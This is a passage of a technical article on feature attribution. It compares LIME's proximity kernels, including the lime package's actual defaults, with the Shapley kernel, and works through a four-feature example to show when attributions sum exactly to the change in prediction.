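# Locality kernels in LIME-style explanations and the exact additivity of attributions

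## Masked inputs, linear surrogates and what it means for attributions to add up

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input (a word in a text, a patch of an image, a column in a table) a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. Two of the best-known methods are LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, and SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). In their general form, both need only the model's outputs. They blank out parts of the input, run the model on the altered copies and fit a linear formula to the results, in which each part's coefficient is its attribution.

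LIME and SHAP weight the altered copies differently. LIME gives more weight to copies closer to the original input, because it is meant to describe how the model behaves near that input. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. SHAP's weights make the attributions add up exactly to the change in the prediction. When copies are weighted by closeness instead, the sum is generally not exact. How much this matters depends on what "add up" means, and the literature uses the phrase in more than one sense.

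### From a prediction to a game

Let N be the set of all d features of a single input. Measuring what a feature contributed requires a version of the input without it, but most models cannot run on an input with missing values. The usual solution is to give each feature a baseline value that represents its absence. A mask is a set S of features to keep. Features in S keep their original values, all others take their baseline values, and v(S) is the model's output on the resulting input. So v(N) is the original prediction, v(∅) is the output when every feature takes its baseline value, and there are 2ᵈ masks in all.

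Game theorists call a function like v, which assigns a number to every subset of a group, a cooperative game. The features are the players, a set of features S is a coalition, and v(S) is the coalition's payoff without the other players. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) described 26 existing explanation methods in these terms, including LIME and SHAP, and found that the methods differ in how they remove features, which output they examine, and how they summarise the game.

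The analyst chooses how to represent an absent feature. For text, LIME sets the count of a masked word to zero. For images, it divides the picture into patches and, according to Lundberg and Lee, fills a masked patch with an average of the neighbouring pixels. *Geo-SMILE* (2026), a relative of LIME for geographic data, sets a masked feature to its median. Other methods blur the masked region or average the model's output over many replacement values drawn from a dataset.

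The choice of baseline can change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider the model x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets an attribution of 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), masking feature 1 leaves its value unchanged, so feature 2 gets the full attribution of 1. The attributions sum to 1 in both cases, which is the correct change in the model's output. The sum is exact only relative to the chosen baseline, so it is no evidence that the baseline was sensible. Masking can also create inputs that never occur in the data, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) when the two features always agree.

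The output v(S) must also be a single number, which for a classifier is usually the score of one class. The probability of that class and its log-odds define different games, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), a paper on fast Shapley values for decision trees, notes that no simple adjustment turns the Shapley values of an output into those of a non-linear function of it.

### Interaction coefficients

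A small example makes the rest concrete. Let xᵢ be 1 if a mask keeps feature i and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that a model with four features has the output

v = 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂ + 6x₁x₂x₃.

Feature 4 is missing from the formula. It is a null feature, meaning one whose presence never changes the output, so the sixteen masks produce only eight cases:

| Features kept (with or without feature 4) | v |
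|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 12 |

Here v(N) = 12 and v(∅) = 0. The formula is easier to read than the table because it separates the output by which features must be present together. Feature 1 adds 2 by itself, features 1 and 2 add another 4 when both are present, and all three features add another 6 when present together. These amounts are the interaction coefficients m({1}) = 2, m({1,2}) = 4 and m({1,2,3}) = 6. All other coefficients are zero.

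Every game has such a formula, however complicated the model behind it. The rule is that v(S) equals the sum of m(T) over all sets T contained in S, the empty set included. Turned round, it gives the coefficients from the outputs:

m(T) = sum over all U ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T|−|U|) · v(U).

For the pair {1,2}, the coefficient is v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅) = 6 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 4. For the empty set, it is v(∅), the baseline output. Game theorists call these coefficients Harsanyi dividends, and mathematicians call them the Möbius transform of v. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) gives a short proof that exactly one set of coefficients reproduces v.

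Coefficients can be negative, which usually means that features overlap or interfere with each other. Lundberg and Lee used a toy sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 otherwise. Each symptom has a coefficient of 5, and the pair's coefficient is 2 − 5 − 5 = −8.

Interactions also determine what feature i adds when it joins a coalition S, its marginal contribution v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that this equals the sum of the coefficients of all sets that contain i alone or i with members of S. In the example, feature 2 adds nothing to the empty coalition, 4 to {1}, and 10 to {1,3}. Feature 2 therefore has no single effect, and any method that reports one number for it is taking some kind of average. If a model has no interactions, a feature adds the same amount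 to every coalition. Every weighted average of its marginal contributions then returns that amount, as *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) points out, so averaging schemes can disagree only when the model has interactions.

### The linear surrogate

An explanation with 2ᵈ coefficients would be useless to a human reader. LIME and SHAP both compress the game into a linear surrogate,

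g(S) = b₀ + the sum of bᵢ over the features i in S,

where the bᵢ are the attributions and b₀ is an intercept. A surrogate of this kind is itself a game, one in which every interaction coefficient for two or more features is zero. It has d + 1 adjustable numbers with which to reproduce 2ᵈ outputs, five against sixteen in the example. If the model has interactions, the surrogate has to be wrong on some masks, and the weights decide which ones.

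Covert and colleagues write LIME's fit, in the limit of unlimited samples, as a least-squares problem that chooses b₀, …, b_d to minimise the sum over all masks of π(S) · (g(S) − v(S))², plus an optional penalty on large or numerous coefficients. The function π is the kernel, and in LIME it decreases with a mask's distance from the original input. The intercept b₀ is a free parameter like the others. Current methods also leave the intercept free; *Geo-SMILE*, for example, penalises only the feature coefficients. A penalty separately distorts the sum of the attributions, so it is easier to omit it for now.

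Two crude kernels that Covert and colleagues analyse show how much the attributions depend on the weights. The first gives weight only to masks that keep at most one feature. In the example, that leaves five masks for five parameters, and the surrogate fits them perfectly with b₀ = 0 and attributions (2, 0, 0, 0), which are the amounts each feature adds to an empty input. The second kernel gives weight only to masks that remove at most one feature. The fit is again perfect, with an intercept of −16 and attributions (12, 10, 6, 0), which are the amounts the prediction falls when each feature alone is removed from the full input. These attributions sum to 28, although the prediction changes by only 12 between the empty and full inputs, because the interaction worth 4 is counted in two attributions and the one worth 6 in three.

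### Three ways of adding up

The surrogate that came out at 28 does reproduce the prediction, since −16 + 28 = 12. Whether its attributions "add up" depends on which of these equations one has in mind:

- match at the input: b₀ + Σbᵢ = v(N), so the surrogate agrees with the model when all features are present;
- match at the baseline: b₀ = v(∅), so the surrogate agrees with the model when none are;
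- completeness: Σbᵢ = v(N) − v(∅), so the attributions account for the whole change from baseline to prediction.

Subtract the baseline equation from the input equation and the result is completeness. Any two of the conditions therefore imply the remaining one, but no single condition implies another. It helps to define the completeness gap as the sum of the attributions minus v(N) − v(∅). Since Σbᵢ = g(N) − g(∅), the gap equals the surrogate's error at the input minus its error at the baseline:

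gap = [g(N) − v(N)] − [g(∅) − v(∅)].

| Surrogate | b₀ | Attributions | Sum | g(N) | Gap | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one feature kept | 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | −10 | baseline match |
| At most one feature removed | −16 | 12, 10, 6, 0 | 28 | 12 | +16 | input match |
| Shapley values, intercept refitted | −3.25 | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 12 | 8.75 | 0 | completeness |
| Shapley values, intercept at v(∅) | 0 | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | all three |

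The row with the refitted intercept uses the example's Shapley values (derived below) and the intercept that minimises the average squared error over all sixteen masks. The model's average output is 2.75 and the attributions contribute 6 on average, so b₀ = −3.25. The surrogate is then 3.25 too low both when every feature is masked and when none is. These errors cancel in the difference between the two outputs, so the sum of the attributions is exact even though the surrogate misses the prediction it is meant to explain.

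Completeness is the only one of the conditions that concerns the attributions alone. The intercept belongs to no feature, so the explanation leaves out anything the intercept absorbs. Many papers subtract the baseline output at the start, which obscures this. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026), for example, defines the value of a coalition as the output on the mixed input minus the output on the baseline, so v(∅) = 0 and completeness becomes Σbᵢ = v(N). This notation is harmless, but it doesn't make a fitted intercept zero, because shifting all the outputs by a constant shifts b₀ by the same constant and leaves the attributions and the gap unchanged.

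### What "local accuracy" assumes

Lundberg and Lee use the name local accuracy for their sum condition, f(x) = φ₀ + Σφᵢ, where φ₀ takes the place of b₀. The equation alone gives only match at the input. The condition implies completeness only because φ₀ is fixed at the model's output with every feature missing. The conference version states this value in a clause attached to the property. The preprint copy omits the clause there, but a later passage on the regression weights gives φ₀ the same value.

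The preprint's uniqueness theorem needs the condition φ₀ = v(∅). The theorem states that only the Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness gives a feature that is already absent from the input an attribution of zero. Consistency means that a feature's attribution cannot fall when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before. The attributions (12, 10, 6, 0) and their intercept of −16 add up to the prediction, so they satisfy local accuracy. Each attribution is the drop in the prediction when one feature is removed, so an already absent feature would get zero, and an attribution could not fall if the feature's marginal contributions all stayed the same or rose. These attributions therefore satisfy all three properties as the preprint words them, but they are not the Shapley values, and only the condition φ₀ =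 v(∅) excludes them.

The vocabulary makes it easy to miss that LIME's attributions need not add up to a particular total. Sarpong and Commey treat local accuracy, completeness and efficiency (the game theorists' word for completeness) as one property. This is right for the surrogate they write down, because its offset is defined as the baseline output. But they also describe that surrogate as the common language of LIME and SHAP, and the properties are not the same for LIME with its free intercept. *Explainable AI for Trees* says that game theorists know local accuracy as "additivity", but in game theory that word normally names a different axiom, about adding two games together. Lundberg and Lee use "additive" in a third sense when they class LIME among the "additive feature attribution methods". They mean only that its surrogate is linear in the mask, which is true whatever its attributions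 sum to.

### The Shapley value

Imagine starting from the baseline and restoring the features one at a time, in some order, crediting each with the change in output at the moment it arrives. The Shapley value of a feature is its average credit over all d! orders. In the example feature 4 earns nothing wherever it comes, so six orders of the other three are enough:

| Order of arrival | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
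|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |

The same average has a form without orders. A coalition S that excludes i makes up exactly the features ahead of i in |S|!(d − |S| − 1)! of the d! orders, so

φᵢ = sum over all S without i of [|S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

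Every row of the table sums to 12. Within any single order, the credits telescope from v(∅) to v(N), so completeness holds before any averaging, and a method can be complete while being arbitrary in other respects. *Explainable AI for Trees* discusses one such method, the Saabas method, which credits features in the single order in which a decision tree tests them. Its attributions sum exactly, but when a tree computes the AND of several equally important features, the method gives those near the root much less credit than those near the leaves.

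Interaction coefficients make the Shapley value quicker to compute. Within an order, the amount m(T) enters the output when the last member of T arrives, and over all orders each member is last equally often. Each therefore collects m(T)/|T|:

φᵢ = sum over all sets T containing i of m(T)/|T|.

Feature 1 gets 2 + 4/2 + 6/3 = 6, feature 2 gets 4/2 + 6/3 = 4, feature 3 gets 6/3 = 2, and feature 4 gets 0. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) places this equal split in the Harsanyi set, a family of attributions that divide each coefficient among the features involved, in shares that may be unequal. Assigning every interaction in the example to feature 1 gives (12, 0, 0, 0), which is also complete.

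### The axioms

So something besides the exact sum has to justify the equal split. The standard justification is a list of four conditions on a rule that turns games into attributions:

- completeness: the attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅);
- symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same attribution;
- null feature: a feature that never changes the output gets zero;
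- linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all of these axioms, though his own list was shorter. Sobolev's Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry, *Shapley value*, gives three axioms, including a version of efficiency that covers both completeness and null players.

The interaction coefficients m(T) give a short proof of uniqueness. In a game whose value is 1 if all members of T are present and 0 otherwise, features outside T are null, so they get zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts by symmetry. These amounts sum to 1 by completeness, so each member gets 1/|T|. Any game is a sum of such games, each multiplied by its coefficient m(T), plus the constant v(∅), which changes no feature's contribution. By linearity, the attribution to feature i must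 therefore be the sum of m(T)/|T| over all sets T containing i, which is the Shapley value.

Of the four axioms, linearity is the hardest to defend as a matter of fairness, but it is convenient. For example, the output of a tree ensemble is a sum over trees, so its Shapley values are sums of the trees' Shapley values. In *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, Neyman (1989) showed that it is enough to impose the axioms on the games that one can build by adding and subtracting restrictions of v itself to smaller sets of players. This largely answers the objection that someone with a single model to explain has no reason to care how a rule behaves on other games.

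Completeness separates the Shapley value from its closest alternatives. Covert and colleagues list several rules that satisfy the other three axioms, including the two crude ones above, which add one feature to nothing or remove one from everything. Another is the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition. In the example, the Banzhaf values are (5.5, 3.5, 1.5, 0), which sum to 10.5. Covert and colleagues favour the Shapley value overall but grant that the property the Banzhaf value satisfies in place of completeness may suit some uses better.

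Without a penalty, the least-squares coefficients are linear in the model's outputs. If the weight of a mask also depends only on how many features it keeps, interchangeable features get equal coefficients, so the fit satisfies symmetry as well as linearity. By the theorem, any such weighting that does not return the Shapley values must violate completeness or the null-feature condition on some models.

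## The exponential proximity kernel and what it weights

LIME's weights have a different purpose from completeness. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining a classifier's prediction by learning an interpretable model locally around it. The idea is that a model too complicated for a linear formula to describe as a whole can still be roughly linear close to one input, just as a short stretch of a curve is roughly straight.

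The distance measure, the kernel width and the rule for drawing masks determine how local the result is. All three differ between images, text and tables in lime, the Python package that implements the method. Several published analyses use a formula that doesn't match the package's defaults. For tables, the defaults put most of the weight far from the input.

### The procedure

To explain one prediction, the package goes through these steps:

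1. Split the input into d features: patches for an image, distinct words for a text, columns for a table.
2. Draw random masks. The first always keeps every feature.
3. Run the model on each masked copy and record its output.
4. Measure each mask's distance D from the full mask, and convert D into a weight that falls exponentially with D².
5. Fit the surrogate b₀ + Σbᵢ to the outputs by weighted ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.
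6. Report the coefficients bᵢ as the attributions.

The fit minimises the weighted sum of squared errors plus the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the intercept, with a penalty strength of 1. For text and tables, the package reports at most ten features by default. If there are more, it first fits a nearly unpenalised regression to all of them, keeps the ten with the largest coefficients and fits again to those. For images the limit is 100,000 patches, so in practice the package drops none.

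An optional setting prints the surrogate's value at the original input next to the model's prediction, so a user can check whether the two match. The package prints no such comparison for the baseline.

### The kernel in the package

The usual formula for the kernel is exp(−D²/σ²). The package takes the square root of this, so with its width setting w the weight is

√exp(−D²/w²) = exp(−D²/(2w²)).

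A width of w in the package therefore corresponds to σ = √2·w, about 1.41w, in the formula. The other defaults are as follows:

| | Images | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | keep each patch with probability 1/2 | pick how many words to remove, evenly from 1 to d, then which ones | redraw every column; a column counts as kept if it lands in its original bin |
| Distance D | cosine | cosine × 100 | Euclidean |
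| Width w | 0.25 | 25 | 0.75√d |
| Copies | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The image and text kernels are identical. Their widths differ by a factor of 100, but the text code also multiplies its distances by 100. The package's online documentation, *lime package*, lists both widths without mentioning this scaling.

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A mask that keeps k of d features is a vector with k ones, and the full mask is a vector with d ones. Their dot product is k and their lengths are √k and √d, so the cosine is k/√(kd) = √(k/d). With the default width, the weight is

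exp(−8(1 − √(k/d))²).

The weight depends only on the share of features kept. Masking half of an image's patches gives a distance of 1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.293 and a weight of 0.50, whether the image has 4 patches or 400. Masking three quarters still gives a weight of 0.14.

For tabular data, the Euclidean distance between a mask and the full mask is the square root of the number of changed columns. This distance is at most √d, so the default width is 75% of the greatest possible distance. When m columns are changed, the weight is exp(−m/(1.125d)), which falls only from 1 to 0.41 as m goes from zero to d.

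### The formulas that papers analyse

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, a generalisation of LIME, write the kernel for images as exp(−m/σ²), where m is the number of masked patches (the Hamming distance from the full mask). They take σ = 0.25 as the default. That is the package's number, but the package applies it to cosine distance, and for an image with 20 patches the two versions have almost nothing in common:

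| Patches kept, of 20 | Weight in the package, w = 0.25 | Weight with the Hamming distance, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 19 | 0.995 | 0.0000001 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| 10 | 0.50 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| 5 | 0.14 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ |
| 0 | 0.0003 | 10⁻¹³⁹ |

Tan and colleagues argue that LIME's explanations are unstable because a half-masked image gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. With weights this small, the ridge penalty dominates the fit and pushes the coefficients towards zero. Their argument is sound for the kernel they write down, but it doesn't apply to the package's default settings, which give the same image a weight of one half. A comment in the package's image code describes the kernel as using Euclidean distances, which may have added to the confusion, since the squared Euclidean distance between a mask and the full mask is exactly m.

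Their surrogate also has no intercept, so it must equal zero when every patch is masked. The package's surrogate can take any value there.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) stays closer to the code. Its kernel for tables includes the factor of 2 that comes from the square root, and its surrogate has an intercept. It gives the default width as √(0.75d), whereas the code has 0.75√d, which is √(0.5625d). The difference is small, since with every column changed, the paper's width gives a weight of 0.51 instead of 0.41. The *gaussian_kernel* documentation page for the R package localModel gives a third version, exp(−m), and describes it as the original article's kernel with σ = 1. That version gives a copy with 10 of 20 features changed a weight of 0.00005.

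A stated width therefore means little without the distance it applies to.

### The effective weight

A mask's influence on the fit depends on both the kernel and the sampling rule. If the sampling rule draws a mask S with probability P(S) and the kernel gives it weight π(S), then in a large sample its squared error contributes to the total in proportion to the effective weight, P(S)·π(S). Without a penalty, two procedures with proportional effective weights converge to the same surrogate, even if their sampling rules and kernels differ.

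For images, every mask is equally likely, so each mask's effective weight is proportional to the kernel. But of the roughly one million masks of a 20-patch image, 184,756 keep exactly ten patches and only one keeps all twenty. The default kernel gives the full mask twice the weight of a half-empty one, which is far too little to offset the difference in counts. Weighting by the kernel therefore raises the average number of patches kept from 10 to only 10.8, and the increase stays below one patch however finely the image is segmented.

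For text, the package makes every number of removed words equally likely, so copies with only one or two words missing are common. Without the kernel, the average copy of a text with 20 distinct words keeps 9.5 of them. Weighting by the kernel, which is the same function as for images, raises this average to 13.8, or about 70% of the words, and the share stays about the same for longer texts. The kernel is therefore much more local for text than for images, solely because the package draws the masks differently.

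LIME always includes the original input in its sample, but this adds little because it is only one row among 1,000 or 5,000. For an image with many patches, it is usually the only row with every patch intact.

### Proximity weights as coin flips

For the Hamming-distance kernel, Tan and colleagues found a simple description of the effective weights. Suppose all masks are equally likely and a mask with m features missing gets the weight exp(−m/σ²). This weight is a product with one factor per feature: 1 for a kept feature and e^(−1/σ²) for a masked one. Summed over all 2ᵈ masks, such products give

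(1 + e^(−1/σ²))ᵈ,

because every feature independently contributes either 1 or e^(−1/σ²). Dividing each weight by this total makes the weights sum to 1. Every kept feature then contributes the factor

p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)),

and every masked feature contributes 1 − p. A mask that keeps k features has the effective weight pᵏ(1 − p)^(d−k), which is the probability of getting that mask by flipping a separate coin for each feature and keeping it with probability p.

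So the width has exactly one effect, which is to set the inclusion probability p:

| σ | p | Share of weight on the original input, 4 features | Same, 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | 99.99996% | 99.9998% |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 93% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 29% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 0.609 | 14% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 0.562 | 10% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.510 | 7% | 0.0001% |
| unlimited | 0.5 | 6% | 0.0001% |

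As σ grows, e^(−1/σ²) approaches 1 and p approaches 1/2, so all masks come to count equally. As σ shrinks, p approaches 1 and nearly all the weight falls on the original input. Almost all the rest goes to masks that remove a single feature, so the kernel approaches one of the crude kernels described earlier, which gives weight only to masks that remove at most one feature. Since p can't fall below 1/2, the average copy loses at most half its features at any width.

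The last two columns show that the degree of locality at a fixed width depends on the number of features. With σ = 1, the average copy loses about one of 4 features but more than five of 20.

The equivalence holds only if the exponent grows by the same amount for every masked feature. It fails when the count is squared, as in the kernel exp(−m²/σ²) that Tan and colleagues write at one point, and it also fails for cosine distance. With cosine distance in a 20-patch image, masking the first patch reduces the weight by half a percent and masking the tenth reduces the remaining weight by 14%, so no single p reproduces the package's image kernel. Setting p = 0.54 most closely matches the average number of patches kept. This corresponds to σ ≈ 2.5 in the Hamming formula, ten times the nominal 0.25.

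An analyst can also flip the biased coins directly and give every copy a weight of 1, a version Tan and colleagues call GLIME-Binomial. It estimates the same surrogate without running the model on copies whose weight is almost zero. With a penalty, the two versions agree only if GLIME-Binomial's penalty is divided by the average kernel weight, (2p)^(−d). For 20 patches and σ = 0.25, that average is about one millionth, so LIME's penalty is effectively about a million times stronger than its nominal value. Tan and colleagues also prove that LIME's estimate stabilizes once the number of copies reaches the order of d⁹·2^(8d)·e^(8/σ²). That many copies are sufficient but may not be necessary.

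### Tables: weights centred away from the input

For tables, the package by default also keeps or masks each column independently at random, but masking is more likely. The package divides each numerical column into four bins, each containing a quarter of the training data. For every copy, it draws a bin at random in each column and counts the column as kept only if that bin contains the original value. Each column is therefore kept with probability 1/4 before any weighting.

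A kernel that multiplies the weight by a constant for every changed column raises the odds of keeping a column by the same factor. The odds start at 1 to 3, and the package's kernel multiplies them by e^(1/(2w²)):

p/(1 − p) = (1/3)·e^(1/(2w²)).

With four columns, the default width is 1.5 and the factor is 1.25, which gives p = 0.29. With 20 columns, the factor is 1.05 and p = 0.26. The kernel has almost no effect, and the average copy still has about three quarters of its columns in the wrong bins.

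With four features, as in the running example, the total weight splits by the number of features kept as follows (the first three rows use the package's defaults and include the guaranteed copy of the input):

| Share of effective weight (%) | 4 kept | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 12.6 | 43.1 | 37.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Text | 0.1 | 57.5 | 33.4 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Tables | 0.8 | 7.2 | 25.8 | 41.4 | 24.8 |
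| Hamming distance, σ = 0.25 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The kernel for tables gives each copy near the input more weight than each copy further away, but there are so many more distant copies that the mask with every column changed gets about thirty times the total weight of the mask with none changed. The total weight in tabular LIME is therefore not centred near the input.

Garreau and von Luxburg describe other ways in which "near" is imprecise here. The package draws new values even for columns that stay in their original bin, so a copy that counts as unchanged can still differ from the input in every column. A value just across a bin boundary counts as changed, while one at the far end of the same bin doesn't. The package also draws each column independently, ignoring any correlation between them. The input affects the distribution of the copies only through its bins, so two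 inputs that share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise.

Masks in this setting define a slightly different game, in which a changed column has no fixed baseline value and v(S) is an average output over random draws. Even v(N) is an average output over the box of bins around the input, so it can differ from the prediction the user wants to explain.

Garreau and von Luxburg also derive the coefficients for a kernel so wide that it has no effect. In that limit, a column's coefficient is the average output when the column falls in the input's bin minus the average output when it falls in another, with all other columns ranging over the whole dataset. This difference is a global summary of the model. With 20 columns, the default p is 0.26 and its limit is 0.25, so the default explanation of a wide table should usually be close to this summary.

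With binning switched off, according to its documentation, the *lime package* draws numerical values from a normal distribution centred on the mean of the training data, unless the user asks for one centred on the input. Switching off binning alone therefore doesn't make the sampling local.

### Narrowing the kernel

Lowering the width makes an explanation more local, but the combined weight of the copies then falls quickly as the number of features grows. For p to reach even 1/2 in a binned table, the kernel must triple the odds, which requires w to be about 0.67, compared with the default of 3.35 for 20 columns. At the lower width, the average weight of a copy is 0.5²⁰, about one millionth, so 5,000 copies have a combined weight of about 0.005, apart from the guaranteed copy of the input. The ridge penalty, which has a strength of 1, would then shrink every coefficient to nearly zero.

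Tan and colleagues describe this failure, and it does occur with narrow kernels. At the default widths, the penalty has little effect. For a 20-patch image, 1,000 copies with an average weight of 0.5 have a total weight of about 500, and the penalty shrinks the coefficients by around 1%. Garreau and von Luxburg tested this on a linear model with 5,000 copies and a wide kernel, repeating each fit 100 times. A penalty of 1 gave results indistinguishable from no penalty, while a penalty of 1,000 visibly shrank the coefficients.

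Even without a penalty, the kernel width has no obvious best value. In *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter on LIME for tabular data, Kopper trained a random forest on data in which one feature had a wave-shaped effect, then explained a point where the wave was falling. With a width of 0.08, the surrogate had a slope of −4.5, which matched the curve at that point. With a width of 2, the slope averaged +0.64, which has the wrong sign.

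In a second simulation, Kopper gave one feature a slope of 5 below a threshold and 0 above it. Kernel widths between roughly 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the slope on the same side of the threshold as the point being explained. Larger widths returned a blend of the two slopes, and smaller ones gave coefficients that varied widely over 100 repeated fits. When the true relationship was linear, any width that wasn't too small worked. The range of widths that worked narrowed as the relationship became more complicated, and a user who needs an explanation doesn't know in advance how complicated the model is.

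The surrogate's goodness of fit can't determine the right kernel width either. As Kopper points out, a very narrow kernel makes the fit look excellent, because only the input itself still counts and many different surrogates pass through a single point. He suggests using the smallest width at which the coefficients are stable. This rule is reasonable, but part of the instability is sampling noise, which more copies would reduce. The width it selects therefore depends on how many times the user can run the model and on the model's shape near the input.

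## Why the Shapley kernel makes the sum exact

The kernel that produces the Shapley value has no width to choose. For a mask that keeps s of the d features, the weight is

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d,s) · s · (d − s)],

where C(d,s) is the number of masks that keep exactly s features. With four features, the weights compare with LIME's default weights for images as follows:

| Features kept | Number of masks | Shapley kernel, per mask | LIME's image kernel, per mask |
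|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 0.0003 |

LIME's weights fall steadily as a mask removes more features, while the Shapley weights fall towards the middle and then rise, forming a symmetric U. As d grows, the weights in the middle shrink relative to those at the ends. With 20 features, a mask that keeps or removes only one feature has a weight of 0.05, and a mask that keeps ten has a weight of about one millionth.

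The Shapley kernel does not weight masks by their closeness to the input, although Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, use it as the proximity weight in LIME's formula and call it a "local" kernel. It gives every mask the same weight as its complement, the mask that keeps exactly the features the first removes. For a 20-patch image, LIME's default kernel gives a copy with one patch missing about 120 times the weight of a copy with only one patch left, while the Shapley kernel gives them equal weight. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, calculate that a mask drawn in proportion to the finite weights keeps any given feature with probability exactly 1/2, whatever the number of features. The average mask is therefore as far from the input as from the baseline. The original input has infinite weight, but so does the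 baseline, which is the mask furthest from it.

### The two infinite weights

The formula divides by s(d − s), which is zero for the empty mask and the full mask. Any error on a mask with infinite weight would make the total error infinite, so the best surrogate has no error on either:

- b₀ = v(∅);
- b₀ + Σbᵢ = v(N).

The surrogate matches the model at the baseline mask and at the input mask, which together imply completeness. The other 2ᵈ − 2 masks, called interior masks, determine only how the total is divided among the features.

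Software can't store an infinite weight, but it can impose the two equations directly. Lundberg and Lee (2017) recommend using them to eliminate two unknowns. The intercept becomes v(∅), and one attribution becomes the total minus the other attributions. In the running example, b₄ = 12 − b₁ − b₂ − b₃, so an ordinary weighted regression has to find only three numbers. Covert and Lee keep all the attributions as unknowns and enforce the total with a Lagrange multiplier, which gives a closed-form solution.

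A cruder method gives the two end masks a very large finite weight. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common in KernelSHAP implementations and numerically unstable. With a finite weight, the surrogate also generally matches the two outputs only approximately.

### From the regression to the Shapley value

The constraints fix the sum of the attributions, so the differences between pairs are enough to determine them all. To find bᵢ − bⱼ, suppose we move a small amount of credit from feature j to feature i. The constraints allow this because the total doesn't change. The surrogate's output rises on masks that keep i and remove j, falls on masks that keep j and remove i, and stays the same on all others. At the best fit, no such move can reduce the error, so the weighted errors must have the same sum in both groups of masks.

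The masks in the two groups come in pairs. For every set U of other features, one group contains U ∪ {i} and the other contains U ∪ {j}. Both masks have the same size and therefore the same weight. Writing w(s) for the weight of a mask that keeps s features, the condition for the best fit is

sum over all U of w(|U| + 1) · [(bᵢ − bⱼ) − (v(U ∪ {i}) − v(U ∪ {j}))] = 0.

So bᵢ − bⱼ is a weighted average of v(U ∪ {i}) − v(U ∪ {j}), the difference between adding i to U and adding j to U. This holds for any positive weights that depend only on a mask's size.

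The Shapley kernel gives this average a simple form. There are C(d−2, s−1) masks of size s that keep i and remove j, and the kernel can be rewritten as

w(s) = 1 / [d · C(d−2, s−1)].

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) uses this version without the factor d, which doesn't affect the fit. The masks of each size that separate i from j therefore have a combined weight of 1/d, however many there are. To get bᵢ − bⱼ, one averages the differences within each size and then averages the d − 1 results with equal weight.

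The Shapley values have the same differences. Subtracting the formula for φⱼ from the one for φᵢ and collecting the terms for each U gives

φᵢ − φⱼ = sum over all U of [v(U ∪ {i}) − v(U ∪ {j})] / [(d − 1) · C(d−2, |U|)],

which is the same average. The regression coefficients and the Shapley values also have the same sum, so they are identical.

In the running example, it is enough to compare each feature with feature 4. Because feature 4 is null, each entry below is simply what the other feature adds to U:

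| Difference | U empty | U has one feature (average) | U has two features | Average over sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ − b₄ | 2 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| b₂ − b₄ | 0 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| b₃ − b₄ | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

The attributions must sum to 12. The three differences already sum to 12, so b₄ = 0. The solution is therefore (6, 4, 2, 0), which are the Shapley values from the first section.

### What the interior weights are for

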